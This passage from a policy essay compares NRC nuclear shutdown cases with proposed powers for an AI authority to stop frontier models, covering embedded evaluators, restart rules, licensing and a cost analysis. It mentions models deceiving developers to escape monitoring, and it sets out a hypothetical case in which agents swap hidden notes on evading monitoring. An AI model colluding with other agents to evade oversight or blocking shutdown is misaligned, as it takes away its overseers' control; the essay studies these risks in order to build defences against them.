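Deciding whether the warning has appeared is harder. Perez finds that existing laws often leave this to the company, which he calls a "self-judging trigger". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds, so even specialists with good access may be unsure. The authority should make this decision, and others should be able to request it. In Perez's scheme, if a company that uses a model presented credible evidence, the regulator would have to evaluate the model and give a decision with reasons within a fixed period.

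### An order that reaches the whole system

The NRC never had to ask whether an operator could physically stop its reactor. For AI agents, Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in force that he surveyed covers the last four, although he counts the two kinds of server as a single gap.

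He would require whoever controls each place to stay able to stop the agent there. In an emergency, the authority could also give orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure suppliers. The recipients would need a way to confirm that an order was genuine, and the agent must not be able to block it.

Perez also plans for the possibility that attempts to stop an agent might fail. Some actions, such as large money transfers, would take effect only after a delay, so a person could still cancel them. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where an agent could not alter them. These are sensible additions to the nuclear rules, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

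### Deciding when a model may return

Under Perez's proposal, every stop order would state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the developer has met them. The Millstone case supports making the restart a separate decision with its own evidence, because the company finally did the work when it needed the NRC's permission to run the plant.

Officials may delay a restart decision because they lose nothing by waiting. Southern California Edison closed San Onofre after waiting eight months for a decision on restart. A deadline for each restart decision would help, as would letting a model return to service in stages, with its riskiest uses last.

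The law should also limit the authority's power to add new conditions for restart. It could adopt the test the NRC applied to Maine Yankee in 1979, under which a new concern could delay the restart only if it was serious enough to justify a shutdown by itself. That test would have been too lenient for Millstone, where hundreds of mostly modest faults showed that the company had lost control of the plant's design. The test would therefore need an exception for developers whose own safety controls had broken down.

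### Who should check the developer's work?

At Millstone, the NRC let the company propose a contractor, but it questioned the contractor's specialists about their financial interests and chose the systems they examined. Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy framework would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to that developer. A separate system would rate and assign evaluators to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

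Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department can approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. Developers don't have to take part, and Perez notes that the verifiers cannot make a company give them access. He would give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and tests, dispute the developer's findings and get an answer from the regulator.

Few people are qualified for this work, and many of them know each other. The NRC faced the same shortage at Millstone and responded by restricting and monitoring the contractor's contact with the company. That slowed the review, but delay is acceptable when a reactor is already shut down. An AI authority that needs an answer within days should approve several evaluators in advance.

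### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared the arrangement to regulators' supervisors who work inside banks, and called on governments to require it of other developers. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he also conceded a basic limit of Anthropic's safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

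Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this access. The table compares METR's team with the NRC's resident inspectors. The details of METR's access come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | A nonprofit evaluation group |
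| Number | At least two at each plant | Six |
| Basis for access | The NRC's legal powers | Anthropic's voluntary commitment |
| Reports | The company cannot edit them | METR publishes them, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Protection against closeness | A seven-year limit and discouragement from socialising | Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it |
| Power to stop the system | Their employer can order it | None |

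Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weak, because they represent a government that can punish the bank.

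Legal authority would not be enough, however. Resident inspectors had it and still missed at least five months of staff sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse, they saw boric acid clogging filters but did not recognise that the reactor's lid was corroding. The two failures have different causes, and embedded evaluators are better protected against the kind at Peach Bottom.

Peach Bottom's operators slept mainly at night, when inspectors were seldom there. Evaluators at an AI company can read logs of what a model did at any hour, but only if the logs are complete and the company does not choose which ones they see. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of relevant transcripts. Evaluators would therefore need a full list of the company's records and the right to search them without telling the company what they were looking for.

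Even then, six people could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. They would have to leave most of the searching to AI, which might share the blind spots of the model under review.

The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the evidence but misjudged it. METR's staff specialise in testing models, which should help, but even they were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said, according to EconoTimes, that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. A useful precaution would be to require evaluators to send specialists elsewhere any observations they can't explain, since a metallurgist might have recognised what the clogged filters at Davis-Besse meant.

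On-site inspectors were much better at checking promises than at discovering unknown faults. At Davis-Besse, they found that FirstEnergy's "dedicated" operator would have other duties. At Peach Bottom, inspectors in the control room made it safe for the NRC to spend a week investigating the tip. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer are therefore worth having, but mainly for testing the developer's claims and making short delays safer.

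Embedded evaluators would do this work better with a legal right to stay and to report directly to the authority. Companies can interpret a voluntary promise narrowly. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's arrangement, but the agreements it signed with four assessors on 16 November gave them less than employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could also let evaluators give the authority trade secrets in confidence, so a developer would not have to withhold them from the authority to protect them from competitors.

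### Tips, reasons and late offers

The NRC learned about the sleeping operators from a telephone call, so an AI authority should make such calls as safe as possible for the caller. California and Connecticut forbid leading AI developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The nuclear cases suggest that these protections should be broader. The guard who filmed his sleeping colleagues at Peach Bottom in 2007 had no responsibility for reactor safety, and an engineer or contractor outside an AI company's safety team might see something just as important.

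Reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. California's law requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring, and New York's does the same from January 2027. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the office receiving the report should do with it.

Protected channels will bring in many minor complaints and some malicious ones. But Millstone averaged 42 allegations a year, less than one a week, and a competent staff could have assessed them promptly. At Peach Bottom, investigators confirmed a serious allegation within five days by interviewing people.

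Publishing reasons would help outsiders judge both decisions to order a stop and decisions not to. Perez would require each stop order to state its reasons. The Davis-Besse case supports also requiring reasons when officials draft an order and then drop it, because otherwise the public may never learn that they considered one. NRC staff now have a month to record such decisions internally. An AI authority could publish its reasons for a stop on the day of the order. If it dropped a draft order, it could publish its reasons within a month.

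Officials could publish what kind of danger they suspect, who tested for it and what the developer must do. The Commerce Department published none of this in June 2026. If officials fear that a full explanation could teach attackers how to misuse the model, they could give the technical details only to the people reviewing the order.

A developer facing a shutdown will often make a last-minute offer. The officials negotiating with it may be tired of the dispute and eager to settle, so other staff should write down how much the offer would reduce the danger and how to verify that. At Davis-Besse, an independent reviewer who saw the NRC engineer's calculation of crack growth would have had good reason to call the plant's offer to run with cooler water nearly worthless.

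Reviewers who have not followed the talks will know less about the case, and their review will take time. But the authority could keep its order in force during the review, so a company would not benefit from the delay by making a weak offer. In 2007 the NRC had a contractor make separate calculations before it let nine reactors with suspect welds run longer, which suggests that regulators can get an outside check when the danger is not immediate.

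### Stopping a safe model

All seven rules could also help an authority stop models that are safe. Developers would lose income and customers would lose a service. The public might lose more. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, a long stop could delay treatments.

Perez would limit each emergency order to the dangerous activity and minimise disruption to other users. The order would lapse after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was needed, and those affected could get a prompt review. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI system. This last duty matters because an authority will hesitate to stop a model if patients might suffer.

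The AI Kill Switch Act has only some of these safeguards. A developer could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security, who issues the shutdown order, to reconsider it. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the developer could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. But the order would have no expiry date and no conditions for restarting. A judge or an independent panel with technical staff would also be a more credible reviewer than the Secretary who issued the order.

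A time limit could let a developer obstruct the tests and wait for the order to lapse. To prevent this, the law could extend an order automatically for as long as the developer withheld access. In other cases, officials would need new evidence, or a good reason why the tests were unfinished, to extend an order.

Political misuse is harder to prevent, especially now that the President can probably dismiss the heads of independent agencies. One safeguard would let officials issue an emergency order alone but require a written finding from an approved outside evaluator before they renew it. A government could still shut down the model of a company it disliked for a week or two, but it would need the evaluator's support to keep the model offline.

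Compensation is the most difficult safeguard to design. The NRC must pay the owner if it takes over and runs a plant, but operators bear the cost of shutdown orders. Paying developers for mistaken stops would be fairer and would make officials more careful, but it could also make them hesitate to order necessary stops. In 2001, NRC staff considered the losses a shutdown would cause FirstEnergy, even though the agency would not have had to pay for them.

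A compromise would be to pay compensation only when a reviewer finds that officials acted without the required evidence, and to take the money from a fund that all large developers pay into. A stop based on reasonable suspicion would not qualify, even if the suspicion proved false, because otherwise officials would again want proof before acting.

### Would a licensing agency be better?

A licensing agency would act earlier, since companies would need its permission before training or using certain models. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from an advocacy group worried about human extinction, proposes an agency much like the NRC. Commissioners from both parties would lead it for staggered terms, and fees from the companies could pay for it. It would issue three kinds of licence:

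- A training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Applicants would have to explain how they would shut down a system that posed unacceptable risks.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second.
- An application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model.

A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual path. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, and later submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear plants do. Eventually regulators might have to approve both the run and the model's release. Belfield expects this to affect only a few companies, each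 once or twice a year.

The nuclear cases offer some support for licensing. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company while officials can still take their time, which is when the NRC has been strictest. The regulator also learns who runs each system, and a licence can include limits like those in a reactor's technical specifications.

The first objection is that regulators may know too little. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. An agency that cannot tell which models are dangerous would either approve nearly everything or delay harmless products.

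The computing used in training is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is twice ControlAI's training threshold. A data centre just large enough to need a compute licence would take about three years to train a model at that threshold, so many licence holders could not realistically train one. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be less persuasive if better methods let developers train powerful models with much less computing.

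Some of ControlAI's prohibitions are also very broad. Under one of them, AI systems could not "improve or develop other AI systems". Amodei says that AI's ability to help build its successors has been driving progress since the summer, so the ban would immediately disrupt the leading companies' current work. ControlAI may want that, but it goes far beyond stopping a model suspected of a particular fault. Amodei's proposed legislation would limit the speed of such work to prevent AI from fully taking it over.

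Even if AI developers were licensed, a regulator would still need a strong power to stop their models. The NRC had licensed every reactor in these cases, and its presumption that a licensed plant is safe gave officials a reason to wait before ordering a shutdown. Three shutdown cases cannot settle whether AI developers should need licences. They better support a narrower authority with a register of the most capable models, a legal right to examine them and the power to stop them.

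### Davis-Besse replayed with an AI model

Suppose a company runs thousands of agents based on a model called Larch. Six other companies built agents with the same purchased training software, and all six found their agents leaving each other hidden notes on how to avoid monitoring. Larch's agents constantly rewrite their shared memory, so testers can check for such notes only by freezing all the agents for ten days. In reality, testers could often examine a copy while the original kept running, but this example assumes they can't, just as nobody could inspect Davis-Besse's nozzles while the reactor was running.

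The authority learns of the problem on day 0 and wants the test done by day 30. The company wants to wait until day 77, when it will replace Larch anyway. A pause would cost the company $20 million a day and its customers another $10 million.

Under the NRC's 2001 practice, officials draft an order. Some want to see the fault in Larch itself, which would require the pause. One of their managers asks the company what it can offer, and the company promises to slow the agents by 16% and assign someone to watch them. Officials agree that a serious incident is unlikely before day 77 and drop the order without recording why. They later learn that the person assigned to watch the agents has other duties.

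Under the proposed rules, a fault found in several systems built the same way is on the list of warnings, so the company has 14 days to show that Larch does not have it. The company submits test results, but an approved evaluator finds that they cover only two-thirds of the agents. On day 14 the authority stops the agents, leaves Larch's ordinary chat service running and publishes its reasons.

The company then repeats its offer. Within three days, two officials who took no part in the talks report that slower agents could still evade monitoring and that the watcher is not full-time. The order stays in force, and the test ends on day 24. If testers find the fault, the company needs another ten days to repair it and have an outsider confirm the repair.

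To compare the costs, assume that if the fault is real, leaving Larch running from day 14 to day 77 carries a 2% chance of $50 billion in damage.

| | 2001 practice | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is real | Larch runs with it until day 77; expected damage $1 billion | The agents are off for 20 days; cost $600 million |
| The suspicion is false | No interruption and no cost | The agents are off for 10 days; cost $300 million |

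On these figures, the proposed rules are cheaper if the fault has more than about a 43% chance of being real. Six faults in six similar systems suggest that it does. The rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a few cases, puts the chance at 7 in 8. At that chance, the expected cost is $875 million under the 2001 practice and about $560 million under the proposed rules. But if the possible damage were $10 billion instead of $50 billion, letting Larch run would be cheaper even if the fault were certain.

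If the suspicion is false, the company loses $200 million and its customers lose $100 million. Neither gets compensation, because the authority had good grounds to act. This is the hardest result of the rules to defend, especially if false alarms are common. If only one such warning in ten were correct, ten pauses would cost $3.3 billion and prevent an expected $1 billion of damage. The authority should therefore publish how often each warning on its list proves correct, and remove those that rarely do.
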